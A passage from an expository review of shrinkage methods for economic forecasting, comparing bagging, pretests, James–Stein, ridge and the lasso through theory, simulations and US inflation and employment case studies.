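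The best curve does not always rise with the t statistic. In the first row, its weight is 0.76 at t = 1 but only 0.33 at t = 3, because no true coefficient is larger than 1 and a t statistic of 3 must therefore be mostly due to chance.

Abadie and Kasy find the same pattern in a broader family of cases, where a share of the coefficients is zero and the rest are normally distributed. A common weight does best when few coefficients are exactly zero, and the pretest does best when many are zero and the rest are far from zero. The lasso does best in between, and elsewhere its error is rarely much higher than the best method's. In their three economic applications, the common weight had the lowest estimated error for the effects of neighbourhoods on children's later earnings, the pretest for the reactions of arms makers' share prices to conflict, and the lasso for a wage equation.

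The lasso does particularly badly when predictors are very weak. If every b is +0.5 or −0.5, ignoring all the predictors gives an expected squared error of 0.25 per coefficient. The best common weight reduces this to 0.20, but the best lasso only reduces it to 0.247. Shen and Xiu (2025) prove a similar result for regressions with weak signals in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, where ridge beats a forecast of zero and the lasso does not. Based on six economic data sets, they suggest that the lasso's main limitation in economic forecasting may be weak signals rather than a large number of relevant predictors.

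### Is bagging ever the best curve?

Bagging would be the best rule for some distribution of coefficients if its weight equalled the normal Bayes weight for that distribution. Stock and Watson write this condition as

ℓ(u) = u[Φ(u−c) − Φ(u+c)] + φ(u−c) − φ(u+c)

If a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1) satisfied the equation, bagging would be admissible in large samples, meaning that no other rule could do at least as well for every possible value of the true coefficients and better for some.

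No proper prior satisfies this equation. The right-hand side is the amount by which bagging adjusts the t statistic, and it vanishes very quickly as u grows. At u = 6 with c = 1.96, it is smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value. The log of the density m would therefore level off, and m would approach a positive constant instead of falling to zero. The area under such a curve is infinite, so m cannot be the density of t statistics under any proper prior.

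For any distribution of coefficients, then, some other curve has a lower expected error than bagging, though the difference may be small. The better curve changes with the distribution, so this does not prove that a single rule beats bagging for every distribution.

### James–Stein: one weight from all the t statistics

The James–Stein estimator is the classic example of the better estimators that Stein proved to exist. It multiplies every OLS coefficient by

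1 − (n−2)/Σtᵢ²

or by zero if this is negative. Unlike the curves above, the weight on each predictor depends on the t statistics of all of them. In the earlier example with fifty predictors and b = 1, the squared t statistics add up to about 100. The weight is then about 1 − 48/100 = 0.52, close to the ideal of one half. As Knox and colleagues note, Efron and Morris derived James–Stein as an empirical Bayes method in 1972. With a normal prior the ideal weight is the same for every predictor, and James–Stein estimates it from the data.

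A common weight works poorly when the coefficients are very unequal. Suppose one of the fifty predictors has b = 10 and the others are useless. The squared t statistics now add up to about 150, so the weight rises to 0.68. Applying this weight to every coefficient leaves about two thirds of the noise in the 49 useless ones and removes about a third of the one strong effect.

Hillebrand and Lee (2012), in *Stein-Rule Estimation and Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, study a version that shrinks towards a factor model. It gives the leading components full weight and multiplies the coefficients on all the others by

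1 − a(T−n)/(n₂F)

where n₂ is the number of minor components, F is the statistic for the joint test that all their coefficients are zero, and a is a constant that sets the amount of shrinkage. Take 200 observations and 50 components, give the first five full weight, and set a to the middle of its permitted range. If F is 1, as noise alone would produce on average, the minor components get a weight of about 0.06. If F is 2, they get about 0.53. The forecast therefore moves from a factor model towards OLS as evidence for the minor components accumulates. In Hillebrand and Lee's simulations, this combination beat both of them only when the signal was neither very weak nor very strong relative to the noise.

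### Ridge: weights that depend on variance

The rules for single t statistics and the basic James–Stein estimator ignore the order of the components. Knox and colleagues prove that, in large samples, their empirical Bayes estimator has the lowest error of any rule that is based on the OLS estimates and gives the same forecast when the predictors are renumbered. A factor model is outside this class because it treats the first component differently from the fiftieth. Ridge regression on the original predictors is also outside this class.

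Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients. If the predictors are principal components scaled to variance 1, the penalty affects them equally, so ridge gives them all the same weight. The common-weight column in the table above shows this case. Ridge behaves differently when applied to the original series.

Let dᵢ² be the variance of component i before scaling. To give the scaled component a coefficient γ, the regression needs coefficients on the original series whose squares add up to γ²/dᵢ². A component with little variance therefore needs large coefficients and incurs a large penalty. Ridge chooses γ to minimise

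(δ̂ᵢ − γ)² + λγ²/dᵢ²

where λ is the penalty per observation. The solution is the OLS coefficient δ̂ᵢ multiplied by dᵢ²/(dᵢ² + λ). For λ = 1:

| Variance of the component, d² | Ridge weight |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |

Ridge weights depend on the target series only through the choice of λ. A component with d² = 0.1 and a t statistic of 4 gets a weight of 0.09 from ridge and 0.99 from a bagged 5% pretest. A component with d² = 40 and a t statistic of 0.5 gets 0.98 from ridge and 0.32 from bagging. In Bayesian terms, ridge gives b for component i a prior variance of dᵢ²/λ, so components with more variance are expected to matter more for the forecast.

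A factor model makes the same assumption in an extreme form, giving each principal component a weight of either 1 or 0. Ridge comes close to these weights when the predictors move together. Suppose 100 standardised predictors all have correlations of 0.5 with one another. The first component then has a variance of 50.5, and each of the other 99 has a variance of 0.5. With λ = 5, ridge gives the first component a weight of 0.91 and each of the others 0.09. If the predictors were uncorrelated, every component would have a variance of 1 and ridge would weight them all equally at 0.17, unlike a factor model.

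De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, use this resemblance to derive a large-sample result. They assume that a few common factors carry all the useful information about the target and influence most of the predictors. The variances of the components that reflect these factors then grow in proportion to the number of series, n, while those of the other components grow more slowly or not at all. The penalty λ must grow with n to suppress noise from the minor components, but more slowly than n so that the weights on the leading components approach 1. Under these conditions, the ridge forecast converges to the forecast of someone who could observe the factors directly.

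The result holds even if n is much larger than T. Compared with the usual theory for factor models, it also allows more correlation among the parts of the predictors that the factors do not explain. Because the result is more general, the proven rate of convergence is slower.

De Mol and colleagues compared ridge and principal-component forecasts twelve months ahead, using 131 monthly US series. The correlation between ridge forecasts and those from ten principal components reached 0.93 for industrial production and 0.94 for consumer price inflation. The correlation was highest for penalties that gave accurate or nearly the most accurate forecasts, and fell to 0.48 and 0.33 under the heaviest penalty they tried. Two forecasts this similar cannot differ much in accuracy, so ridge is unlikely to improve much on a good factor model when the predictors have a strong common structure.

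Ridge therefore shares the factor model's weakness when the target depends on a component with little variance. De Mol and colleagues point out that the lasso avoids this problem because its choice of predictors depends on the target.

### The lasso with correlated predictors

Soft thresholding describes the lasso only when the predictors are uncorrelated. When applied to the original series, the lasso keeps some and drops others, and which of several highly correlated series it keeps can be almost arbitrary.

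In De Mol and colleagues' exercise, lasso forecasts that used 5 to 25 series had correlations of 0.81 to 0.85 with the factor forecasts. The selected series changed over time, though the replacements generally came from the same economic category. De Mol and colleagues attribute this partly to the strong correlations among the series, and warn that the list of selected series is no easier to interpret than principal components. For example, the presence of housing starts in the list would not show that housing drives inflation.

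The lasso's exact zeros also depend on using the most probable coefficient values under a double-exponential prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. These values can be exactly zero, while the posterior mean almost never is. Abadie and Kasy similarly point out that the best rule in their family of cases does not set estimates to zero, even when most of the true coefficients are zero. The lasso's expected error is still often close to that rule's.

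### Choosing the amount of shrinkage

Every method has at least one setting that determines how much it shrinks: c for the pretest, bagging and the lasso, p and g for BMA, and λ for ridge. Choosing these settings to fit the estimation sample as closely as possible would give OLS.

One alternative is to estimate the expected error by formula. For a common weight w, Stein's unbiased risk estimate of the cost per coefficient is

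(1−w)² × (average t²) + 2w − 1

The first term measures how far the rule moves the estimates, and the rest corrects for their noise. The minimum is at w = 1 − 1/(average t²), which is nearly the James–Stein weight when there are many predictors.

Cross-validation estimates the error directly by leaving out part of the data and predicting it from the rest. Abadie and Kasy prove that when there are many coefficients, both approaches achieve nearly the same error as the best possible setting. This holds for a wide range of coefficient distributions, including ones in which many coefficients are close to zero. But the proof requires the estimates to be independent of one another and does not cover overlapping outcomes or relationships that change over time.

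With time series, leaving out one observation at a time is not enough. Outcomes measured over several periods overlap, so if the neighbouring dates stay in the sample, the regression has already seen most of the outcome it is supposed to predict. It can then seem to forecast well by fitting noise, and cross-validation will tend to choose too little shrinkage. Stock and Watson therefore leave a gap around each date:

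1. For each date in the estimation window, remove that date and the 2h + 2 dates on either side.
2. Estimate OLS on the remaining dates and compute the t statistics.
3. Predict the outcome for the removed date, using ψ with a trial value of its settings.
4. Repeat for every date, and choose the settings with the smallest average squared error.

For a four-quarter horizon, this removes 21 quarters around a date in the middle of the window. That is a large part of a window of about 100 quarters, so the coefficients in step 2 are noisier than those in the actual forecast.

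Step 2 also uses dates after the one being predicted. The final forecast still uses no future information as long as the window ends at the forecast date, but this step assumes that the relationship between predictors and target is stable within the window. A forecaster who doubts this can instead make trial forecasts in date order, each using only earlier data, and choose the settings that would have forecast best so far. In their working paper, Stock and Watson use this approach, called predictive least squares, to choose weights for combining small regressions. It needs an initial stretch of data before the first trial forecast, which leaves fewer errors to compare.

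The data may provide little information about how much to shrink. Stock and Watson found some series, including price inflation, hard to forecast. For many of these, the cross-validation error was almost the same over a wide range of settings. The smallest cross-validation error is also too optimistic an estimate of out-of-sample error, because the forecaster chose the settings to minimise it.

De Mol and colleagues choose λ so that ridge explains a given share of the target's variance in the first ten years of data, and then keep it fixed rather than using cross-validation. They report results for nine shares. Ridge worked well when the total penalty, λT, was between about half and ten times the number of predictors. This range is wide, which suggests that the exact choice matters little. But they identified the range from the same forecasts they used to judge ridge, so the best result in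 it overstates what a forecaster could have achieved at the time.

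## Simulations: error when the true coefficients are known

A forecaster using real inflation data never learns the true coefficient on unemployment, so a low forecast error may reflect a good method or a lucky period. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true coefficient, generates thousands of artificial data sets from it, and applies every method to each. The researcher can then see which method has the lowest error at each predictor strength b, and whether the large-sample formulas for bagging and shrinkage still hold with 50 or even 25 observations.

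### One weak predictor

Lukas and Hillebrand designed their simulations to resemble forecasts of monthly inflation from changes in unemployment. The target equals a constant, plus β times the predictor, plus an unpredictable error. Each month the predictor equals 0.66 times its previous value plus a new shock, which matches the persistence of monthly changes in US unemployment. The true β is b standard errors, with b between 0 and 4. For each combination of b and sample size, they ran 10,000 simulations and compared several forecasts, including these four:

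- a forecast with no predictor, which is the average past outcome
- OLS with the predictor
- a pretest that keeps the predictor if its t statistic exceeds 1.64, a one-sided 5% test that assumes the effect is positive
- the same pretest bagged over 299 resamples

The table gives their results for 50 observations and a one-month horizon. The figures are MSEs after subtracting the unavoidable error and multiplying by 100.

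| True b | No predictor | OLS | Pretest | Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.69 | 9.41 | 6.19 | 6.42 |
| 0.5 | 6.63 | 10.69 | 8.18 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 9.30 | 10.07 | 10.71 | 8.48 |
| 2 | 21.81 | 9.94 | 14.16 | 10.49 |
| 4 | 74.98 | 9.74 | 11.08 | 10.76 |

Bagging is the best of the four only at b = 1, but it falls short of the best by at most 1.73, at b = 0. OLS falls short by up to 4.72, the pretest by up to 4.22, and the forecast with no predictor by up to 65. So bagging is a reasonable choice for a forecaster who has no idea how strong the predictor is. Leaving the predictor out is better if b is known to be below 0.5, and OLS is better if b is known to be above 2.

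The figures contain some simulation noise. The expected error of OLS doesn't depend on b, yet the OLS column ranges from 9.41 to 10.69. Most of this noise affects a whole row at once. When Lukas and Hillebrand repeated the exercise for a 1% test, the error with no predictor at b = 0 was 2.93 instead of 4.69, although that forecast involves no test. The gap between it and OLS changed less, from 4.72 to 5.16. Comparisons across a row are therefore more reliable than comparisons down a column.

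Leaving the predictor out becomes more attractive in shorter samples. Large-sample theory implies that including and excluding it are equally good at b = 1. But with 25 observations, the error at b = 1 was 23.81 for OLS, 17.67 with no predictor and 18.13 for bagging. At that sample size, bagging was not the best of the four methods at any of the five values of b. With 200 observations, the errors at b = 1 were close, at 2.26 for OLS and 2.06 with no predictor.

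A more persistent predictor widens this gap. When Lukas and Hillebrand raised the persistence from 0.66 to 0.9, the OLS error with 25 observations and b = 1 rose to 37.97, more than double the error with no predictor. A slow-moving series has few independent movements in 25 months, so the data contain little information about its effect. With persistence of 0.9 and 50 observations, bagging was the best of the four only at b = 2.

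At a six-month horizon, t tests also become less reliable. The 5% test kept a useless predictor in 14% of simulations with 25 observations and in 10% with 50. Even so, with 50 observations and a persistence of 0.66, bagging again had the lowest error only at b = 1.

### Shrinking towards a small effect

When a predictor fails its test, Lukas and Hillebrand's own rule sets the coefficient to one standard error in the expected direction instead of zero. The test is whether b exceeds 1. If b equals 1, the t statistic is approximately normal with mean 1 and variance 1, so a one-sided 5% test has a threshold of 2.64. Bagging this rule gives a coefficient, in standard errors, of

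t[1 − Φ(c−t)] + φ(c−t) + Φ(c−t)

where c is the threshold. The first two terms are the usual result of bagging a one-sided pretest. The last term adds one standard error for each resample in which the predictor fails, averaged over all the resamples. At the 5% level, the two bagged rules turn the OLS estimate into these coefficients:

| OLS estimate, in standard errors | Ordinary bagging | Lukas and Hillebrand's rule |
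|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 2.90 | 2.65 |

The new rule gives almost no weight to estimates below 1, and it shrinks large estimates more than ordinary bagging does. In the simulations with 50 observations, its error was 7.18 at b = 1, compared with 8.48 for bagging, and 7.76 at b = 2, compared with 10.49. The error of 7.76 is also 22% below the OLS error.

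When the predictor was useless (b = 0), the rule's error was 10.70, worse than OLS and far worse than the 6.42 of ordinary bagging. At b = 0.5 it was slightly worse than ordinary bagging, at 8.24 against 7.50. A wrong guess about the sign would increase the error more. If b is −1, a rule that sets the coefficient near +1 has a squared error of about 4, compared with 1 for leaving the predictor out. The rule's advantage at b = 1 also disappeared with 25 observations and a persistence of 0.9, where its error was 26.93 against 25.42 for ordinary bagging.

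Hillebrand, Lee and Medeiros (2012), in *Bagging Constrained Equity Premium Predictors*, use a known sign more cautiously. They require the coefficient, or the forecast itself, to be positive, and smooth that restriction with bagging. They also find in simulations that this can improve forecasts in samples of realistic size.

### Choosing a model by its past forecasts

With several candidate predictors, many forecasters choose the model that would have forecast best in the past. This seems safer than relying on fit, because a model can fit the sample well and then forecast badly. Hirano and Wright (2017), in *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty*, show that this approach has a hidden cost. They compare three ways of choosing among all possible subsets of predictors:

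- *Full-sample fit.* Choose the subset with the best Akaike criterion and estimate it on the whole sample.
- *Past forecasts.* Replay history over the second half of the sample, choose the subset with the best forecasts, and then re-estimate it on the whole sample.
- *Split sample.* Choose the subset by the Akaike criterion in the first half, and estimate its coefficients on the second half only.

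The last two depend on the order of the observations. Suppose a single predictor has a full-sample coefficient of 1.5 standard errors, the average of 2.5 in one half of the sample and 0.5 in the other, in the same units. The split-sample rule keeps the predictor if the first-half coefficient exceeds 2. If the 2.5 came first, the rule keeps the predictor and forecasts with the second-half coefficient of 0.5. If the 0.5 came first, it drops the predictor, even though the full-sample coefficient is the same.

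If the true coefficient is constant, the order of the observations contains no information about it. In a regression with normal errors and fixed predictors, the full-sample OLS coefficients contain all the information that the sample has about the true ones. A rule that also uses the order only adds randomness to the forecast. Hirano and Wright prove a large-sample version of this argument that doesn't require normal errors. They split the running total of the evidence for each predictor into two parts:

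evidence up to fraction r of the sample = r × (full-sample evidence) + noise(r)

The noise is a Brownian bridge, a random path that starts at zero and returns to zero at the end of the sample. It is independent of the full-sample evidence and unrelated to b. Choosing by past forecasts picks up this noise because it uses the whole second half of the path, whereas choosing by full-sample fit uses only the end, where the noise is zero.

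### Averaging out the noise

The forecaster can remove this noise by simulation:

1. Estimate the coefficients on the full sample and hold them fixed.
2. Generate an artificial noise path and add it to the full-sample evidence.
3. Apply the selection rule to this artificial history and record the coefficients it produces.
4. Repeat with new noise paths (Hirano and Wright use 100) and average the coefficients.

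The Rao–Blackwell theorem implies that, in large samples, the averaged rule's expected squared error is never higher than the original rule's, whatever the value of b. The method requires no resampling, so it also suits data that are correlated over time.

Bagging removes the same noise, because drawing observations at random scrambles their order. It also varies the full-sample estimate across resamples, which smooths the jump between keeping and dropping a predictor. Bagging therefore changes the result of choosing by full-sample fit, which averaging over noise paths does not. But bagging has no guarantee like the one the Rao–Blackwell theorem provides. With three or more candidates and one useful predictor, there are values of b for which it does not improve on choosing by past forecasts.

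In their *Supplement to "Forecasting with Model Uncertainty"* (2017), Hirano and Wright calculate the average error of each method when every true b is equally likely to lie anywhere between −3 and 3. They sum the errors over the predictors and report them in units of σ²/T.

| Method | One predictor: plain | Noise averaged out | Bagged | Three predictors: plain | Noise averaged out | Bagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
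| OLS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Full-sample fit | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.01 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.03 |
| Past forecasts | 1.52 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 4.57 | 3.13 | 2.84 |
| Split sample | 2.08 | 1.55 | 1.16 | 6.51 | 4.42 | 3.39 |
| James–Stein | – | – | – | 2.76 | 2.76 | 2.78 |
| Lasso | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 2.45 |

Without bagging, every selection rule is worse than OLS, and choosing by past forecasts is worse than choosing by fit. With three predictors, bagging cuts the error of choosing by past forecasts by 38%, but the result is only 5% below the error of OLS. James–Stein and the lasso have even lower errors, and bagging barely changes them because their weights are already smooth.

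The lasso's lead depends on the predictors being fairly weak. If b can range from −6 to 6, the lasso's error with three predictors rises to 3.42, because the penalty Hirano and Wright use shrinks strong coefficients too much. James–Stein has an error of 2.95, still just below that of OLS. Bagged selection by past forecasts has an error of 3.26, and none of the bagged selection rules beats OLS in this range.

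### One useful predictor among several

Averaging over a whole range of b values makes nearly every predictor useful to some degree. Hirano and Wright also consider the case where only one candidate has a non-zero coefficient. They look for methods that have a lower error than a rival at every value of that coefficient:

- With two or more candidates, bagged selection by full-sample fit beats OLS.
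- With three or more, selection by past forecasts with the noise averaged out beats OLS, James–Stein, and selection by full-sample fit, bagged or not.
- With four or more, the bagged split-sample rule beats the same rivals.
- With five or six, selection by full-sample fit is better without bagging.

In the last result, bagging clearly does harm. It adds error for every useless predictor, and with four or five of them the added error outweighs the gain on the useful one.

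The success of the split-sample rule is more surprising, since it estimates coefficients on half the data. It probably succeeds because bagging makes it shrink coefficients heavily. With one predictor and a t statistic of 1, the bagged split-sample rule multiplies the OLS coefficient by 0.26, whereas bagged selection by full-sample fit multiplies it by 0.69. At a t statistic of 4, the multipliers are 0.92 and almost 1. Heavy shrinkage of small coefficients helps when most predictors are useless. A forecaster could get much of the same effect by bagging a pretest with a higher threshold, so this result is not a strong argument for splitting the sample.

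These comparisons use large-sample formulas. To check the formulas, Hirano and Wright simulated regressions with 100 observations, up to 20 predictors, and errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The results generally agreed with the formulas. With 20 predictors, however, all the methods tended to have somewhat higher errors than the formulas predict, because the forecaster also has to estimate the predictors' variances and correlations.

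Forecasters can also combine the candidate models instead of choosing one. Hirano and Wright weight each model's forecast by its fit or its past accuracy, and find that the combined forecast is generally more accurate than the forecast from a single selected model. When the weights are based on past accuracy, bagging or averaging out the noise lowers the error further. After either step, no weighting scheme is clearly best.

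### Many weak predictors

Kilian and Inoue simulated regressions with many weak predictors, and found that bagging tended to reduce the out-of-sample MSE by a large amount.

The single-predictor results are compatible with this, because small gains and losses add up across predictors. In the earlier example with fifty weak predictors, bagging gained only about 0.25% of σ² per predictor, but it reduced the pretest's MSE from 1.31σ² to 1.19σ². If all fifty predictors were useless, bagging would increase the pretest's MSE by about 0.1σ²/T per predictor, or 2.5% of σ² in total.

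### Coefficients that change over time

Most of these designs make forecasting easier than it is with macroeconomic data. Lukas and Hillebrand use a single predictor whose sign is known, and Hirano and Wright's simulated predictors are independent of one another. Neither includes the target's own past values as a competing source of information. The most important simplification is that the true coefficients stay the same, whereas in real data the link between unemployment and inflation, for example, may be strong in one decade and weak in the next.

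Hirano and Wright simulate one such case. A single coefficient changes each period by a random step with standard deviation ω, but the forecaster treats it as constant. The table gives T times the excess MSE, with T = 100 observations and an error variance of 1, so a value of 1 means the MSE is 1% above the unavoidable error.

| Method | ω = 0 | ω = 0.02 | ω = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sample fit | 0.58 | 2.40 | 6.30 |
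| Full-sample fit, bagged | 0.66 | 2.13 | 6.00 |
| Past forecasts | 0.53 | 2.19 | 6.00 |
| Past forecasts, bagged | 0.49 | 2.10 | 6.35 |
| Split sample | 0.31 | 3.24 | 9.92 |
| Split sample, bagged | 0.20 | 2.37 | 6.97 |

For the first four methods, the error at ω = 0.04 is about ten times as large as with a constant coefficient. Bagging hardly changes it, and even makes selection by past forecasts slightly worse. The order of the observations now matters because recent ones contain more information about the current coefficient than old ones, and bagging discards that information along with the noise.

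Averaging can do so little here because bagging and shrinkage mainly reduce sampling error, which is the smaller source of error here. OLS on the full sample estimates the average coefficient over the past 100 periods. By a rough calculation, at ω = 0.04 the gap between this average and the current coefficient contributes about 5.3 to the figures in the table, while sampling error contributes only about 1.

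A rolling window changes this balance. For ω = 0.04, the best window for OLS is about 43 observations. The outdated coefficient and sampling error then contribute about 2.3 each, for a total of 4.6 instead of 6.3. Sampling error, which shrinkage can reduce, is then half of the total.

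## Case studies: bagged regressions for US inflation and employment

When unemployment is low, firms compete harder for workers, wages rise faster and prices tend to follow. Economists call this link between economic activity and inflation the Phillips curve and have long used it to forecast inflation. But they can measure activity in dozens of ways, each measure is at best a weak predictor, and the link has changed over time. US inflation is therefore a natural test for bagging.

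### Thirty predictors of consumer prices

Inoue and Kilian (2008), in *How useful is bagging in forecasting economic time series*, asked whether indicators of real activity lower the MSE of forecasts of US consumer price inflation. They had 30 candidate predictors and evaluated monthly forecasts from 1983 to 2003, including some made twelve months ahead.

They bagged two kinds of regression, one on the correlated predictors themselves and one on factors extracted from them, keeping a factor only if it was significant in a preliminary regression. The competing methods included a factor model, several shrinkage estimators, forecast combination, Bayesian model averaging, an unbagged pretest and an autoregression.

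In the working-paper version of the study, Kilian and Inoue (2005) conclude that bagging was "almost as accurate or more accurate than the best alternatives". They add that large reductions in MSE relative to existing methods are possible. The importance of the first claim depends on how accurate the best alternatives were.

Some of the figures appear in a survey of fifteen years of research on US inflation by Stock and Watson, in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*. Twelve months ahead, a forecast from a single factor had an RMSE of 0.80 relative to an autoregression. The other many-predictor methods had RMSEs between 0.97 and 1.14 times that of the factor forecast. Multiplying the two gives the last column of this table:

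| Forecast, twelve months ahead | RMSE relative to single factor | RMSE relative to autoregression |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso (the most accurate) | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Single factor | 1 | 0.80 |
| Least accurate many-predictor method | 1.14 | 0.91 |
| Autoregression | 1.25 | 1 |

Bagging falls between the first and third rows, so its MSE was between 17% and 40% lower than the autoregression's. This is a large gain, but a forecaster could have gotten most or all of it from one factor, without bagging. The single factor beat almost every other method, usually by a small margin. Lukas and Hillebrand also read the study as showing that bagging performed about as well as shrinkage and forecast combination.

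### A weak benchmark and a favourable period

Stock and Watson call the ratio of 0.80 surprisingly low and suggest two reasons. One is that the autoregression is a weak benchmark. In 2001 Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian proposed a simpler one, which forecasts that inflation over the next four quarters will equal inflation over the last four. It was substantially more accurate than an autoregression from 1984 to 1999. Atkeson and Ohanian compared it with 264 versions of the Phillips curve, whose RMSEs were between 0.99 and 1.94 times as large. A method could therefore beat an autoregression comfortably in those years without beating this simpler forecast.

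Weak benchmarks also affect other work on many predictors. In 2003, Jonathan Wright applied Bayesian model averaging to 30 predictors. The RMSEs for 1987 to 2003 were well below those of an autoregression with one lag, but Stock and Watson attribute the difference mainly to the autoregression's poor forecasts.

The other reason is the starting date. In an earlier exercise by Stock and Watson, the RMSE of a forecast based on unemployment was 0.89 times that of an autoregression in 1970 to 1983, but 1.01 times in 1984 to 1996. Such forecasts were most successful in predicting the fall in inflation that followed the jump in unemployment in 1980. An evaluation that begins in 1983 includes the end of that episode, while one that begins a year or two later does not.

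Some of the gain may remain against a better benchmark. The survey also covers a 2008 study by William Gavin and Kevin Kliesen, who used factors to forecast four inflation series over 1983 to 2007. Their RMSEs were 5% to 12% lower than those of both an autoregression and Atkeson and Ohanian's rule, which uses last year's inflation rate as the forecast. If Inoue and Kilian's factor forecast had the same advantage over that rule, their bagged forecasts would be between 15% better and 8% worse than the rule. This range is rough because it combines two studies with different data.

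Stock and Watson conclude that gains from many-predictor methods are "modest and not systematic". Groen, Paap and Ravazzolo (2009), in *Real-Time Inflation Forecasting in a Changing World*, are more optimistic. They average over regressions with different predictors, including activity, interest rates and surveys, and allow the coefficients, the error variance or both to shift at unknown dates. They also use the data as first published where revisions matter. The versions that let at least the error variance shift gave very accurate forecasts, especially after 1984. Because the method also adapts to change, its success does not show that averaging alone improves forecasts.

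### From 30 predictors to 130

Bagging did much worse when Stock and Watson applied it to a larger set of predictors to forecast nine monthly US series, including consumer prices and employment. For each series, they computed principal components from the other 130 series in their data set, used a formula to bag a 5% pretest, and forecast from July 1974 to the end of 2003.

Their benchmark was a simple average of forecasts from many small regressions, each using one predictor and the target's own lags. It beat bagging for every series at every horizon. Bagging's MSE was 14% to 60% higher one month ahead and 54% to 142% higher twelve months ahead. Averaged over all series and horizons, the relative MSEs were:

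- 0.96 for a factor model
- 1.10 for an autoregression
- 1.54 for bagging with a 5% test
- 1.28 for bagging with a 1% test

The number of predictors explains much of this. In large samples, each useless component adds about 0.38σ²/T to the MSE of a bagged 5% pretest. With 360 months of data, 30 useless components add 3% of σ², and 130 add 14%. Stock and Watson had about 175 months at the first forecast date, so 130 useless components would add 28%. A 1% test reduces the amount each useless component adds to about 0.15σ²/T, which is consistent with the improvement from 1.54 to 1.28.

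The bagged forecasts were also very similar to OLS forecasts, with an average correlation of 0.96. Empirical Bayes, which estimates from the data how many components matter, weighted them very differently. For consumer prices and unemployment at the end of the sample, it gave nearly full weight to the first few components and very little to the rest, much like a factor model.

The two studies also differ in their forecast periods and benchmarks, so the number of predictors may not be the whole explanation. But the results agree with Kilian and Inoue's original advice to use bagging when there are many fewer predictors than observations.

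### One predictor at a time

Lukas and Hillebrand tested bagging in the simplest case, with a single predictor. Using US data from January 1948 to July 2013, they forecast the difference between average consumer price inflation over the next 1, 3, 6 or 12 months and the latest monthly rate. The predictor was either the change in unemployment or the growth of industrial production. They estimated each regression on the most recent 24 or 60 months.

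The benchmark has an intercept but no predictor. It forecasts that inflation will change from its latest monthly rate by the average change in the estimation window. The table gives MSEs relative to this benchmark, with unemployment as the predictor, a 24-month window and a test at the 1% level. The last row is the paper's own bagged rule, which shrinks the estimated effect towards a small value of the expected sign instead of towards zero.

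| Forecast | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1.059 | 1.092 | 1.080 | 1.066 |
| Pretest | 1.004 | 0.994 | 1.007 | 0.973 |
| Bagged pretest | 1.006 | 1.025 | 1.012 | 0.980 |
| Lukas and Hillebrand's rule | 0.991 | 1.011 | 0.992 | 0.967 |

One month ahead, the OLS forecast is 5.9% worse than a forecast that ignores unemployment, while the bagged forecast is only 0.6% worse. Twelve months ahead, OLS is 6.6% worse and bagging is 2% better. Bagging therefore avoids most of the loss from OLS, but it improves little on a forecast that uses no predictor.

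The results are similar in the other settings. Two predictors, two windows, two test levels and four horizons make 32 comparisons. Ordinary bagging had a lower MSE than OLS in all 32, but it beat the forecast with no predictor in only 6, and never by more than 2%. Lukas and Hillebrand's rule beat the forecast with no predictor in 14, by at most 3.3% in MSE, or less than 2% in RMSE.

The plain pretest was more accurate than its bagged version in 21 of the 32 comparisons, which is what theory predicts if the predictors are nearly useless. The size of the OLS losses also suggests that they are. A useless predictor should raise the MSE by about 1/24, or 4%, with a 24-month window, and by about 1/60, or 1.7%, with a 60-month window. The actual losses for unemployment one month ahead were 5.9% and 2.2%.

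But Lukas and Hillebrand's rule beat ordinary bagging in 31 of the 32 comparisons. That would be surprising if the predictors were useless, because the rule did badly with useless predictors in their simulations. No single value of b accounts for both results. The effect of unemployment may have been close to zero in some decades and larger in others, which would also fit the history of the Phillips curve.

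Lukas and Hillebrand used a 95% model confidence set to check which differences could be due to chance. The forecast with no predictor stayed in the set at horizons of one, three and six months but dropped out at twelve. This is statistical evidence that activity data improve forecasts a year ahead, though Lukas and Hillebrand describe the total gains as very modest. With the settings in the table, the twelve-month set includes the plain pretest on unemployment but excludes ordinary bagging.

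This small gain is over a fairly weak benchmark. The forecast with no predictor starts from a single month's noisy inflation rate, whereas Atkeson and Ohanian's rule averages inflation over a whole year. All the forecasts in the table share that one-month starting point, so the comparison between them is fair, but it does not show that any of them would beat Atkeson and Ohanian's rule.

The short windows also put OLS at a disadvantage. With 24 months of data, its coefficients were very volatile and often changed sign. In Stock and Watson's nine-series comparison, most methods forecast better with an expanding window than with a ten-year rolling window. Using all the past data would leave less sampling error for bagging to remove, although the coefficients might then be out of date.

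### Employment growth

Employment growth is easier to forecast from other series than inflation is. In Stock and Watson's nine-series comparison, outside predictors contributed relatively more to forecasts of employment and other real variables than to forecasts of inflation, which depended more on past values.

Rapach and Strauss (2010), in *Bagging or Combining (or Both)*, compared two ways of using 30 potential predictors of US employment growth:

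- *Bagging.* Bag a regression that starts with all 30 predictors and drops those that are not significant.
- *Combining.* Estimate 30 regressions, each with one predictor and past employment growth, and combine their 30 forecasts.

Combining forecasts is a much stronger benchmark than OLS or an unbagged pretest because it is a form of heavy shrinkage. If the 30 predictors were uncorrelated, a simple average of the 30 forecasts would multiply each OLS coefficient by 1/30. But most employment indicators rise and fall with the business cycle, so each small regression picks up much of the same signal. Averaging keeps that signal and reduces the noise specific to each predictor, much as a one-factor model does.

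Bagging instead tries to measure each predictor's separate effect. It can pick up information that only one or two series contain, but it has to estimate 30 coefficients together. Lukas and Hillebrand describe its employment forecasts as very competitive with the combined ones. But Stock and Watson, using 130 components, found that bagging did worse than a simple average for employment at every horizon. The two studies' inflation results differ in the same way.

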